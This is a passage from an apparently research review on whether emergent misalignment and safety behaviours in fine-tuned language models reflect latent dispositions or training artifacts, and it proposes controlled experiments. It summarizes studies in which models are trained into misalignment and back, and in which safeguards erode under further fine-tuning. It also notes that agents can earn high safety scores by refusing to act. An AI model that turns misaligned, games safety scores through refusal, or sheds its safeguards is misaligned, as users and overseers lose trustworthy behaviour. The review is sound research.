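The fine-tuning runs in disposition studies are probably too short to cause this kind of plasticity loss. Huang and colleagues' longest first phase lasted 1,024 steps, or about 8 million tokens assuming 500 tokens per example. The smallest model in the Vietnamese experiment began to lose plasticity after about 57,000 steps and 30 billion tokens, which is more than 3,000 times as many tokens.

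Weights in particular can barely grow in such a run. Even at the higher of Huang and colleagues' learning rates, Adam could move a weight by only about 0.0005 over the whole phase. If a typical weight is 0.02 in size, it could grow by at most about 3%.

But a model may have lost plasticity before the study begins. The power law predicts that a model with 7 billion non-embedding parameters starts to lose plasticity at about 9 trillion training tokens. Llama3-8B, which Ji and colleagues used in their resistance test, is about that size and was trained on 15 trillion. The prediction extrapolates from models less than a twentieth as large, with a different design and a constant learning rate within each task, so it is a reason to check Llama3-8B for lost plasticity but does not show that the model has lost any.

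Pretraining settings also affect how well a model learns later. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks, including safety training. Models with more than the usual weight decay of 0.1 generally did better after fine-tuning. For one 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, raising the decay to 0.3 increased the pretraining loss slightly, from 2.609 to 2.621, but improved its reasoning after fine-tuning.

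If two such models responded differently to the same safety data, the cause could be weight decay rather than disposition. However, Han and colleagues measured final performance, not learning speed, and the models with more weight decay also had better-organized internal representations. Those models may have had a better starting point without learning faster.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did not study dispositions, adapters or fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. None of the work described here has shown that lost plasticity caused a fine-tuned behavior to survive counter-training. Lost plasticity is a more plausible cause after many rounds of training or after a damaging round. For example, the collapsed models in Paudel and Sheshappanavar's experiments relearned facts more slowly than new models did, even after an optimizer reset.

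### When longer pretraining makes a model easier to disturb

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was about 3% worse at following instructions and 2% worse on a set of science questions than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before fine-tuning. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

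Their explanation is that pretraining gradually makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of smaller models, it did more damage the longer the model had been pretrained. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate also did more damage after longer pretraining. Random noise isn't directed at any particular disposition, so this sensitivity is general. Lowering the fine-tuning learning rate reduced the damage, but sometimes the model then learned less of the new task.

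Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the damage to pretrained abilities as

forgetting ≈ ½ × distance² × curvature,

where distance is how far fine-tuning moves the weights and curvature is that of the pretraining loss in the direction of the move. If the distance is 0.1 and the curvature is 10, the loss rises by 0.05. With a curvature of 40, the same movement raises it by 0.2. In their tests, the formula usually overestimated the damage, especially at high fine-tuning rates.

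Learning rates matter here because they limit the curvature of the loss. In plain gradient descent, the highest curvature tends to rise until it reaches about 2 / learning rate and then stay near that value. Lowering the rate from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻⁵ would raise that ceiling from 5,000 to 50,000. Adam rescales its steps, so these figures don't apply to language models trained with it, but a lower rate may still allow higher curvature.

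*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* tested this on public models by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed. Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B trained at a constant learning rate for most of pretraining and lowered it only near the end. Their sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose sharply when it fell. When the researchers fine-tuned SmolLM3 from different checkpoints, forgetting jumped at the same point. This suggests that the falling rate matters more than the number of tokens, although the researchers say they can't claim causation.

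It can't be the only factor, because Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all of their small models and still found that models trained on more tokens were more sensitive. But longer runs also spend more steps at low learning rates, so their experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of low rates from the effect of more tokens.

Watts and colleagues reduced forgetting by changing how models were pretrained. In models with 60 million parameters, a higher peak learning rate and a shorter decay period both reduced it, even where they made the pretrained model worse. They also trained OLMo-2-1B on its last 50 billion tokens with an optimizer that favors low curvature. This version scored almost the same as the ordinary one before fine-tuning (42.9 against 43.2), but forgot 22% to 35% less on three of four fine-tuning datasets. Both versions had trained on the same text,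 so the difference in forgetting is unlikely to come from what they learned in pretraining.

### A rival explanation for rebound that grows with pretraining

In Ji and colleagues' experiments, TinyLlama models with more pretraining lost their positive tone faster. Overtraining could explain this without a pull toward the pretrained distribution.

The learning rate also differed between these models. *TinyLlama* (2024) describes a cosine schedule that falls from 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 4 × 10⁻⁵. If the schedule covered all 3 trillion tokens, the rate was about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ at 2 trillion, 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ at 2.5 trillion and 4 × 10⁻⁵ at the end. The versions that rebounded most would then also have had the lowest rates. But the rate would have fallen by only about 6% between 0.1 and 0.5 trillion tokens, where the rebound first became noticeable. A falling rate could therefore explain why the rebound grew later,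 but it is unlikely to explain why it began.

Springer and colleagues' results also fit poorly with the spring analogy. If pretraining data acts as the stiff spring, more of it should protect pretrained abilities better, but in their experiments it made those abilities more fragile. A defender of elasticity can reply that instruction tuning moves a model away from its pretrained distribution, while Ji and colleagues' negative data moved it back. Springer and colleagues did not measure how quickly a fine-tuned behavior reverses, so overtraining remains an untested explanation for rebound.

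An unrelated behavior would help distinguish general sensitivity from a pull toward the pretrained distribution. Researchers could teach each TinyLlama version to end its answers with one invented word, then train it to use a different one. If longer-trained versions are more sensitive in general, they should make the swap faster. A pull toward the pretrained distribution should not have this effect, because pretraining favors neither word. Training the models to drop the invented word would be a poor test, because pretraining favors ordinary answers and both explanations predict a faster return to them.

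| If longer pretraining mainly causes | Return to behavior that pretraining favors | Swap between invented words |
|---|---|---|
| A stronger pull toward the pretrained distribution | Faster | No change |
| Greater sensitivity to any update | Faster | Faster |
| Lost plasticity | Slower | Slower |

More than one of these could be true. If a longer-trained version needed 40% fewer steps to lose its positive tone and 30% fewer to swap the words, sensitivity could account for most of the change, and only the remainder would be evidence of a pull. Testing SmolLM3 just before and just after its learning rate fell would help show how much of the sensitivity comes from the schedule, because both versions would have seen nearly the same amount of text.

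### The neutral-task probe

Researchers can adapt the Vietnamese test to disposition studies as a neutral-task probe, which measures how fast a model learns something unrelated to the behavior under study. They copy the model before the first phase and after each later one, train every copy on the same neutral data with a new optimizer and the same learning rate, and discard the copies. The probe should use the same kind of adapter as the main experiment, or full fine-tuning if the main experiment uses that.

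Suppose counter-training takes 200 steps in one model and 100 in another. If the first model also needs twice as many steps to learn the neutral task, its slower learning in general is enough to explain the difference. If both learn the neutral task equally fast, the first model's resistance to counter-training is specific to the behavior, though it could still come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

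A neutral task is hard to choose because earlier training can affect how well a model learns it. In the 27-million-parameter model, the average loss while learning Vietnamese was 2% higher after training on Japanese than after English. This difference was larger than the 314-million-parameter model's improvement before its decline. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues therefore compared only probes that followed languages with similar effects on learning Vietnamese. In a disposition study, bad advice and good advice might likewise prepare a model differently for the same neutral task, particularly if one set of answers is longer. Using several dissimilar neutral tasks would make such an effect easier to detect.

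The probe should also record the loss on ordinary text. If a model learns the neutral task at normal speed but its loss on ordinary text rises much more than before, the model has become more sensitive, which learning speed alone would not show.

Such a probe could help explain why misalignment and realignment training both gradually became less effective over Zhang and colleagues' five rounds. If the model had also become slower at learning a neutral task, lost plasticity would be a better explanation than a disposition that hardened with each round.

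## Order, mixture and surface features of the training data

A model with normal plasticity can still end up different after training on the same examples in a different order. A network with a single weight is enough to show this. Suppose the weight w starts at 0, examples of type A pull it toward 1 (gradient w − 1), and examples of type B pull it toward −1 (gradient w + 1). With a learning rate of 0.1 and 20 examples of each type, the results are:

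| Order of the same 40 examples | Final weight |
|---|---|
| All A, then all B | −0.77 |
| All B, then all A | +0.77 |
| A and B alternating | −0.05 |

Each training step removes a tenth of the effect of all earlier steps, so after 20 examples of B, 12% of A's effect remains. The latest phase dominates even though the network had no tendency toward A or B before training.

Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and helpful conversations, either mixed together or with the conversations after the code. Insecure code made up 20% to 90% of the mixtures. After training on these, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22% to 25% of the time when asked to format them as Python strings, and GPT-4.1 did so 31% to 43% of the time. When 10,000 conversations followed the code, the rate for the same request was 0.41%. The amounts of data were not matched exactly, but GPT-4o's rate hardly varied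 with the proportions in the mixture, so the arrangement probably explains most of the difference.

Order also matters because each gradient depends on where the previous step left the weights. With plain gradient descent, training on batch A and then batch B, instead of the reverse, changes the final weights by about

learning rate² × (H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

Here g is a batch's gradient and H is its Hessian, a table of how the gradient changes with each weight. In the one-weight network, both Hessians are 1 and the starting gradients are −1 and 1, so the formula gives 0.01 × (−2) = −0.02. This matches the difference between the actual final weights, −0.01 and 0.01.

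*First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko, 2026) tested the formula on nine transformers with up to 7 billion parameters. The formula matched the measured difference almost exactly when both were computed on the same batches. But the step size at which order began to matter varied a thousandfold between models and pairs of tasks, so no single step size is small enough to avoid order effects in all of them. Estimates from one sample of data also failed to predict how order would affect performance on another.

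A neural network's loss has many low points, and *The Order Is The Message* (2026) notes that the order of the data can determine which one training reaches.

### What Adam's running average adds

Cutting the learning rate tenfold makes the effect of data order 100 times smaller under plain gradient descent. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, shows that with AdamW the effect shrinks only about tenfold over the same number of steps. The steps also shrink tenfold, so order matters as much as before relative to the total movement of the weights.

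The cause is Adam's running average of past gradients, which spreads the effect of each gradient over many steps. In a window of 16 steps with β₁ = 0.9, the first gradient has had 81% of its effect by the end and the last has had only 10%. If training stops there, the model misses about nine gradients' worth of movement (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on). If a new phase begins with the old optimizer state, this leftover movement still pushes the model toward the old data. The push hardly matters over 1,000 steps, but it could matter in a reversal that takes five or ten.

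The random order of training data can also decide a close comparison. Sweeney fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on two mixtures of mathematics and code, using 25 random orders for each. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, comparing one run of each mixture would give the wrong winner about 44% of the time. By Sweeney's formula, a reliable comparison would need more than 170 orders per mixture. This is a hard case because the true difference was tiny, but a small difference in reversal speed between two single runs could also come from random order.

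### Hysteresis and origin

Hysteresis means that a system's state depends on the path it took as well as on its current conditions. This alone does not show that a model has a disposition toward good behavior, because the one-weight network is also path-dependent and has no natural state. If a model returned from bad advice to good more easily than it went the other way, that would be more informative about whether good behavior is its natural state, provided that the two sets of data differed only in whether the advice was good.

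Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, reports hysteresis in DPO, which learns from preferences between answers. A setting called β governs the balance between following those preferences and staying close to a reference copy of the model. Pollanen trained some copies of Mistral-7B for 200 steps at β = 0.01, and others for 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. The second group did worse on three logic questions, with an average score of −0.12 against +0.29 over five seeds. (A positive score means that the model finds the correct answer more likely.)

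The second group also had twice as much training, which could explain the result even if the path had no effect. A group trained for 400 steps at 0.01 would have been a better comparison. If the path was the cause, there is still no evidence that the weaker reasoning had been latent in the original model.

Training order can also leave a trace in a model's internal activity. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on six consecutive sets of facts about people identified only by random aliases. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity could tell aliases in the first set from those in the last with over 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, against 50% for guessing. Training again on an earlier set moved that set to the "most recent" position.

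Because the aliases were invented, the history recorded in this trace comes entirely from fine-tuning. A similar trace after counter-training would therefore not show that a behavior was there originally. However, the direction that encoded recency was nearly the same in separate runs, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the pretrained model already had it. As with Nadaf's persona directions, fine-tuning can store something new in existing structure.

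### Long safe answers and short risky ones

Rao and colleagues tested for hysteresis, meaning whether a model that had been misaligned and then realigned would keep any trace of the misalignment. In doing so, they found a problem in their own data. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,000 financial questions, each paired with a risky answer from an existing dataset and a safe answer written by GPT-4o. Some runs used risky, then safe, then risky answers, and others used safe, then risky, then safe answers.

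The experiments used two LoRA settings. One was a single rank-1 adapter with an alpha of 256 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. The other put rank-32 adapters throughout the model, with an alpha of 64 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. Each checkpoint generated 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

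In both settings, misalignment fell sharply after 40 good examples, which took five training steps. Checkpoints were saved only every five steps, so the change may have been even faster. The model then stayed aligned through a second round of bad advice, so this looked like snap-back to a well-established disposition, followed by persistence.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues evened out the lengths, the second round of bad advice misaligned the model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. They also say in the abstract that the rapid realignment largely disappeared, but their account of the results supports this less clearly than it supports the renewed misalignment.

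It is uncertain why length had this effect. Longer answers give a model more tokens to learn from, so the good phase may have trained the model more strongly. The judge may also have rated longer answers as safer. Shortening an answer can also remove warnings and reasons, so the adjusted answers may have differed in more than length.

The length of training answers can affect a model's behavior on unrelated tasks. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned three models on short factual answers of about 30 tokens, whereas the models' usual answers to general instructions averaged about 340. After fine-tuning, the models' typical answers on an instruction-following test shrank from 190 words to 20. Scores fell by an average of 35 points on four tests that require a written answer, but hardly changed on a multiple-choice test. When asked for a letter to a friend entirely in lowercase,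 one model wrote a single eight-word sentence that began with a capital.

Across 60 fine-tuned models, those whose answers shrank most also tended to lose the most accuracy. This correlation doesn't prove that length caused the losses, and the models also failed more often when their answers became much longer than usual. But misalignment tests rely on written answers too, so a change in style could look like a change in disposition.

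Rao and colleagues' result therefore undermines one kind of evidence about emergent misalignment but, as they note, does not show that the phenomenon is absent. Even with answer lengths matched, bad advice misaligned the model and good advice realigned it, so the content of the answers must have mattered. The result also does not settle whether the misalignment was latent or created, since either kind could be sensitive to answer length.

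The evidence also comes from only one main model, one judge and eight questions. Four hundred answers to eight questions are less informative than answers to 400 different questions, because one or two questions can account for most of a change, as they did in Cundy's experiment. A standard test of compliance with harmful requests showed no strong sign of misalignment.

Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden turn in the adapter's path, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. They found one near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with misalignment and did not recur in later phases.

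The quick realignment that Wang and colleagues observed in GPT-4o supports the persona account, but they used different data, so their result would need its own check for answer length.

### Safety and helpfulness in both orders

Training objectives can also make one behavior look more durable than another. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, on 144 simulated tasks. In one, a user asks for a larger dose of a patient's medication without saying how much, and a safe agent would find out before changing the record. Another model gave each attempt separate scores for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3.

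Plaut trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO and LoRA, on safety alone, helpfulness alone, or one after the other in either order. For safety training followed by helpfulness training, the measure of persistence was

safety persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only).

A value of 1 means the later helpfulness training did not reduce safety, and 0 means it removed the whole safety gain. Helpfulness persistence uses the same formula with the two objectives swapped. With adapters of rank 64 and β = 0.05, average persistence was 0.80 for safety and 0.17 for helpfulness. The main results, at rank 16, were similar at 0.84 and 0.11.

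The ratio can be unstable because the formula divides by a number close to zero when training on either objective alone gives nearly the same helpfulness score. At rank 64 and β = 0.1, average helpfulness persistence was −0.16, mostly because of one model with a value of −1.32 and a confidence interval from −10.40 to −0.24.

The asymmetry is weak evidence that safety is the more deeply rooted disposition, because the two kinds of training were not equally effective. All four models also scored poorly on safety before this training and tended to act at the first opportunity, so the behavior that lasted was the one they had seemed to lack, rather than the one they already showed. Some caution may still have been latent, since their developers had trained them for safety.

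In Plaut's experiments at rank 16 and β = 0.05, safety training alone raised average safety from 1.35 to 2.39, while helpfulness training alone left average helpfulness at about 2.2. The models may have had little room to improve in helpfulness, but helpfulness training was weak even when there was room. After safety training had reduced helpfulness to 1.48, helpfulness training raised it only to 1.62. Plaut doubts that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective but doesn't rule it out.

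The amount of data does not explain the persistence of safety, since the objectives had similar numbers of preference pairs, between about 10,000 and 13,400 each. DPO also keeps the model close to a reference copy, which in the second stage was the model produced by the first. Plaut argues that this constraint cannot explain the persistence either, because it also applied in the first stage, which changed the models much more. This argument holds only if both objectives pushed the model equally hard, and the scores suggest that they did not.

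Safety training may also work against helpfulness much more than helpfulness training works against safety. An agent can usually get a perfect safety score by refusing to act, which earns nothing for helpfulness. But being helpful doesn't require being unsafe, and the two scores were almost uncorrelated in the transcripts Plaut used for training.

The result also varied with which judge supplied the preferences and which did the scoring. Plaut used two judges and always tested a model with the one that had not supplied its training preferences. At rank 16 and β = 0.05, safety persistence was about 1.0 when GPT-5 mini supplied the preferences and Qwen 3 32B did the scoring, but about 0.7 with the roles reversed. In the reversed setup, one model, Phi 4, kept more of its helpfulness (0.76) than its safety (0.62). These smaller comparisons are noisy, but a fixed difference between two dispositions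 should not depend so much on the judges. The data and objectives are the better-supported explanation for the asymmetry.

### Documents in a fixed cycle

A behavior can also return because the training order repeats. Yang and colleagues first demonstrated this effect in a 2024 experiment with news articles. They named it anticipatory recovery because the network starts to recover its performance on each document before that document's turn in the cycle.

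Yang and colleagues used plain gradient descent, which keeps no optimizer state, so leftover averages could not have caused the recovery. The recovery was stronger with Adam, even though they reset Adam's state for every document. It was also stronger in larger models, with a sharp increase between 160 million and 410 million parameters. It appeared with cycles of up to 200 documents, and in some image models too.

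The documents contained no information about which one came next. Yang and colleagues found evidence that documents close together in the cycle come to affect the network in similar ways, so training on one also helps with its neighbors. It helped with the documents before it almost as much as with those after it, so the network was not really predicting the sequence. The weights of the network's last layer moved in a spiral, with one turn per cycle, so they came back toward their earlier position as each document approached.

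The recovery also appears in a toy model with a fast part, which fits the current document, and a slow part, which gradually brings neighboring documents closer together. The toy model does not explain why the effect is strongest in language models.

This recovery could occur in a study of dispositions if a team trained on the same good and bad examples several times in the same order. Harmful behavior might then return near the end of each good phase, before training returns to the bad examples. Yang and colleagues saw the recovery during the second full cycle, so a single bad-good-bad sequence is probably too short to produce it.

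### How replay keeps a behavior alive

Replay means mixing old examples into new training data. Researchers use it to prevent forgetting, but it can also happen unnoticed and make a behavior look durable.

Very little replay may be enough to sustain a behavior. Suppose unrelated training lowers the rate of a behavior by 0.1 percentage points per step, so that it would disappear after 1,000 steps. Suppose also that one example of the behavior appears every ten steps and restores a tenth of the total loss so far. Once the rate has fallen ten points, each replay restores the one point lost since the previous replay, so the rate stays at about 90% however long training continues. With 32 examples per step, the replayed examples make up only 0.3% of the data. These figures are invented, but the mechanism is general. The gradient from an example of the behavior is small while the model still shows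 the behavior, and grows as the behavior fades.

In *Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners* (2022), Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan taught new tasks to a 3-billion-parameter model that had already learned from 50 datasets. Without replaying old data, the model forgot how to do a separate group of tasks that it had previously managed without specific training. Replaying 0.25% of the old data almost completely prevented this, and 1% kept performance steady. None of the replayed examples came from that group of tasks, so replay can preserve a broad ability and not just the replayed examples. However, the amount of replay was larger than the percentages suggest, since 1% of 50 datasets with 100,000 examples each is 50,000 examples, or a third of the mixture if the new task has 100,000.

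Forgetting can be reduced without access to the old data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that text the model generated before fine-tuning worked about as well as real pretraining data. It nearly eliminated forgetting and allowed much higher learning rates without the usual loss of old abilities. The main exception was small models trained on so much text that they had little capacity left. These models could learn new material only by giving up some of the old.

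This agrees with Huang and colleagues' theory that a model rebounds when new data no longer contains its most frequent answers, especially if those answers are uniform. Replaying the model's own answers puts the frequent ones back into the training data.

The content of the replayed data affects what a model retains. Shi and colleagues trained a model on equal numbers of new factual examples and its own answers to general instructions. This reduced the average drop on five general tests from 28.1 points to 2.4, and the model learned about as many new facts. When they instead replayed text that the model had generated outside its usual chat format, accuracy at following instructions fell by 14 points rather than about 3.

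Dubiński and colleagues trained models on mixtures of code and conversation, and their results can be read in the same way. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The other 10% of the data kept training it to answer ordinary questions well, so the low rate doesn't necessarily show that its good behavior was deeply rooted. When the prompt resembled the code data, for which the mixture had no good examples, 25% of its answers were misaligned.

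Replay can easily enter counter-training by accident. Dubiński and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write their benign conversations, so training on them also rehearsed usual assistant behavior. Similarly, a few bad examples that slipped through a filter could sustain a harmful behavior. If such a behavior survives 10,000 steps of supposedly clean training, researchers should first check whether the data still contains examples of it.

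## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

An experiment about a behavior's origin needs a control behavior that researchers know was absent before fine-tuning. They would train separate copies of one model on either the suspect behavior or the control, then put each copy through counter-training and re-exposure.

Emergent misalignment is a broad tendency, so its control must be one too, rather than a single invented fact. One candidate is a habit of telling people to act only on even-numbered dates. Researchers would train one copy of the model on harmful financial advice and another on sound financial advice that includes the date rule, then test both on unrelated subjects such as health and travel. If the date rule didn't spread to those subjects, they would need a different control.

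The two behaviors should match in four respects. The original model should show them equally rarely, and both should take about the same number of steps to learn the first time. Their training answers should be equally long, since length alone changed Rao and colleagues' results, and equally varied, since uniform answers can speed up a reversal.

Zhou's experiment is the closest existing one to this design. It used invented facts, such as that the element of Myrorak is zoridium. Each fact served as a learned fact in some runs and as a control in others, so an unusually easy fact could not favor one side. Every copy in a group stopped first-phase training at the same checkpoint, once all of them had passed their tests.

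### The savings comparison

Suppose the suspect behavior takes 400 steps to learn and, after counter-training, 50 steps to relearn. Its relearning savings are

(400 − 50) / 400 = 87.5%.

Suppose a control behavior that the model acquired only through fine-tuning takes 400 steps to learn and 80 to relearn, a savings of 80%. If the behavior under study shows savings of 87.5%, only the 7.5-point difference is evidence about its origin, because fine-tuning alone can produce the rest. Without the control, the full 87.5% would look like strong evidence of a latent disposition.

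The difference is small, so researchers should test the models often. If they tested only every 50 steps, they would record 50 steps for the suspect and 100 for the control, and the excess would grow to 12.5 points. Both models should also start re-exposure from equal scores and with a new optimizer.

A third group of models can show how much of the savings comes from earlier training in general. Plantinga and colleagues compared models that had lost German with models that had learned English before French and never learned German. The models that had lost German needed 12.8% fewer steps to reach the same accuracy in German, only slightly less than their 14.3% advantage over models trained on French alone. The general benefit of learning an earlier language therefore explains little of the savings. The researchers also left out the usual learning-rate decay late in training, so that a trace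 of German could not survive merely because the weights had almost stopped changing.

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) uses simple button games to test a model on a rule it has practiced, on the reverse of that rule, and on sequences that never earned a reward. Faster learning of an unpracticed sequence can't be relearning. The researchers read the probability of every possible sequence directly from the model, which avoids the random error of sampling answers. A disposition study could similarly measure the probabilities of a fixed set of good and bad answers.

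### How much seeds can change

The 7.5-point excess matters only if it is larger than the variation between random seeds. Suppose savings vary between seeds with a standard deviation of five points. With three seeds for each behavior, the standard error of the difference is

5 × √(2/3) ≈ 4.1 points.

With so few runs, a difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 11.3 points, to be significant at the 5% level. An excess of 7.5 points would not be significant, but with five seeds for each behavior it would be barely significant.

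Variation of this size is realistic. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on harmless general instructions and tested 150 checkpoints with 440 unsafe requests each. In the most extreme case, a Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, after four passes through the same data each time.

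Even repeated tests of one checkpoint gave different results, because the models chose their words partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. A higher temperature made the Llama models more harmful on average, but the results for different seeds overlapped so much that a single run could have shown the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on the Mistral models. Harmfulness rose or stayed level with more passes through the data, so the results also depended on when training stopped.

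Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on its own answers to the same questions, and it lost much less of its safety than it did when trained on human-written answers. Most of the damage therefore came from the content or style of the human-written answers, rather than from the mechanics of fine-tuning. A disposition study could train a copy the same way to measure how much of an apparent reversal comes from the procedure alone.

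Seeds also affected relearning in Zhou's experiment. In one version, the advantage of learned facts over control facts was about three times as large with one seed as with another. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which investigates the origin of cognitive biases in language models, measures the variation across three fine-tuning seeds before comparing the results with the original models' biases. It notes that such comparisons are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

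### A plan with 72 runs

Testing each artifact in a separate experiment would be wasteful, and it could miss effects that appear only in combination. A factorial plan tests every combination of the settings:

2 behaviors × 3 learning rates × 2 fine-tuning methods × 2 orders × 3 seeds = 72 runs.

The experiment compares LoRA and full fine-tuning, each at its own low, middle and high learning rate. Between first learning and re-exposure, every model trains on the same counter-training data and the same unrelated text. Putting the counter-training first tests whether the behavior returns during the unrelated training, and putting it last tests whether the behavior persists through the unrelated training.

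| Comparison | Artifact it tests | Disposition view predicts | Training view predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect and control, 36 runs each | Savings that any trained behavior would show | Higher savings for the suspect | About equal savings |
| Three learning rates, 24 runs each | Step size and erasure | An excess at every rate that leaves earlier learning intact | Savings that change with the rate for both behaviors, with little excess |
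| LoRA and full fine-tuning, 36 runs each | Limits of the adapter | An excess with both methods | No excess, or one that depends on the method |
| Counter-training first or last, 36 runs each | Recency of the counter-training | An excess in both orders | No excess, or one that depends on the order |
| Three seeds in each setting | Chance | An excess larger than the variation between seeds | Any excess within that variation |

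Under both explanations, the learning rate, method and order can change how quickly the two behaviors return. The explanations differ on whether the suspect behavior still returns faster when those settings are the same.

Every run contributes to every comparison, so the plan is more sensitive than it would be if each comparison used only three seeds. Matching each suspect run with the control run that has the same settings and seed gives 36 pairs. If the excess varies between pairs with a standard deviation of seven points, the standard error of its average is 7/√36, or about 1.2 points. An average excess of 7.5 points would then be clearly distinguishable from zero, although three pairs from a single setting could not establish it. The estimate of how the excess differs between LoRA and full fine-tuning is less precise, with a standard error of 2.3 points, because each method has only 18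 pairs.

More seeds cannot make up for a badly chosen control, because all 72 runs compare the same two behaviors, which may differ in ways unrelated to origin. Each additional control adds 36 runs, so a plan with five controls needs 216. The suspect's savings of 87.5% would stand out if the controls' savings ranged from 76% to 82%, but not if they ranged from 70% to 90%.

Testing how quickly the model learns a neutral task in each run would reveal general changes in learning speed. Measuring the model's internals could help show whether counter-training had erased a behavior or only hidden it.

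### Comparing models at equal capability

Models fine-tuned for the same number of steps may still have learned different amounts. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that researchers should choose training settings by how well the model learns its intended task, and only then compare safety.

Their results for SafeLoRA, a version of LoRA meant to preserve safety, show why. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on science questions and counted how often a judge rated its answers to unsafe requests as harmful.

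| Version | Accuracy on science questions | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA, most accurate | 74.1% | 3.6% |
| SafeLoRA, safest | 67.7% | 3.3% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate | 69.9% | 6.7% |

The safest SafeLoRA version appears slightly better than ordinary LoRA, but it learned less. The version closest to ordinary LoRA in accuracy gave almost twice as many harmful answers. But on mathematics problems, SafeLoRA more than halved the harmful answers at nearly the same accuracy, so learning less doesn't fully explain its benefit there.

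Low capability can also look like misalignment. After training on multiple-choice questions, some Qwen models answered safety questions with a single letter, and the judge classified many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Results also depended on the test. After mathematics training, the Llama model seemed safer than the original on one set of unsafe requests but less safe on another. A study of model dispositions should therefore check that answers are coherent and use more than one test and judge.

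In the factorial plan, each phase should end when the model reaches a set level of skill on that phase's data, rather than after a set number of steps. This matters especially when misalignment appears late, as Schreiber and Goldstein found with insecure code, because two runs could stop at the same step, one before the misalignment appears and the other after.

Small changes in a test can overturn a claim of durability. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reexamined two safeguards designed to survive further training. The safeguards could fail after small changes to the setup, such as a different random order of the data or different training software. A single narrow test can therefore also make a suspected disposition look more durable than it is.

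### Whether the control was really absent

Testing the original model cannot prove that a control behavior was absent, because a suspect behavior can have a starting rate of zero even when it is latent.

We can partly check whether the model already had information about invented facts. Zhou gave each question eight possible answers and rejected the 12.6% of candidate facts for which the model already ranked the intended answer first. Guessing would have produced 12.5%, which suggests that the model had no useful information about the facts. There is no such check for the date rule, which could draw on pretraining text about lucky days and astrology.

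A partly latent control would bias the experiment against the disposition view, because the control's earlier history would raise its savings and shrink the suspect's excess. A clear excess would therefore still support that view, but a missing excess would be harder to interpret.

Differences in how well the two behaviors fit what the model has already learned create the opposite bias. Harmful advice can use the model's existing representation of a reckless speaker, while the date rule may have nothing as useful to build on. Harmful advice could then show higher savings even if the original model never tended to give it.

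Choosing a control behavior that takes equally long to learn only partly solves this. If a latent disposition makes the suspect behavior easier to learn, a control learned equally fast must be simpler in some other way. Matching the learning times would then hide the disposition's effect on learning speed and introduce a new difference between the behaviors.

A better approach is to use several controls that fit the original model to different degrees. Researchers could estimate fit from the probability the model assigns to each set of training answers before fine-tuning, then plot savings against it. If the suspect's savings were no higher than its fit predicted, a latent disposition would not be needed to explain them. Savings well above that level would be harder to explain under the training view. The estimate would be imperfect because the probability of the training answers may not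 capture how easily the behavior spreads to other subjects.

### Models with a known pretraining history

Researchers who control pretraining can use the suspect behavior as its own control instead of matching it to a different behavior. They can pretrain one model on ordinary text and another on text without the suspect behavior, then fine-tune both in the same way.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used this approach successfully for knowledge, pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters on data from which text on hazardous biology had been filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on that subject, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining. A model can therefore recover suppressed knowledge much faster than a model that never had it can learn it. This is good evidence for the disposition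 view's general idea that hidden material speeds up a return.

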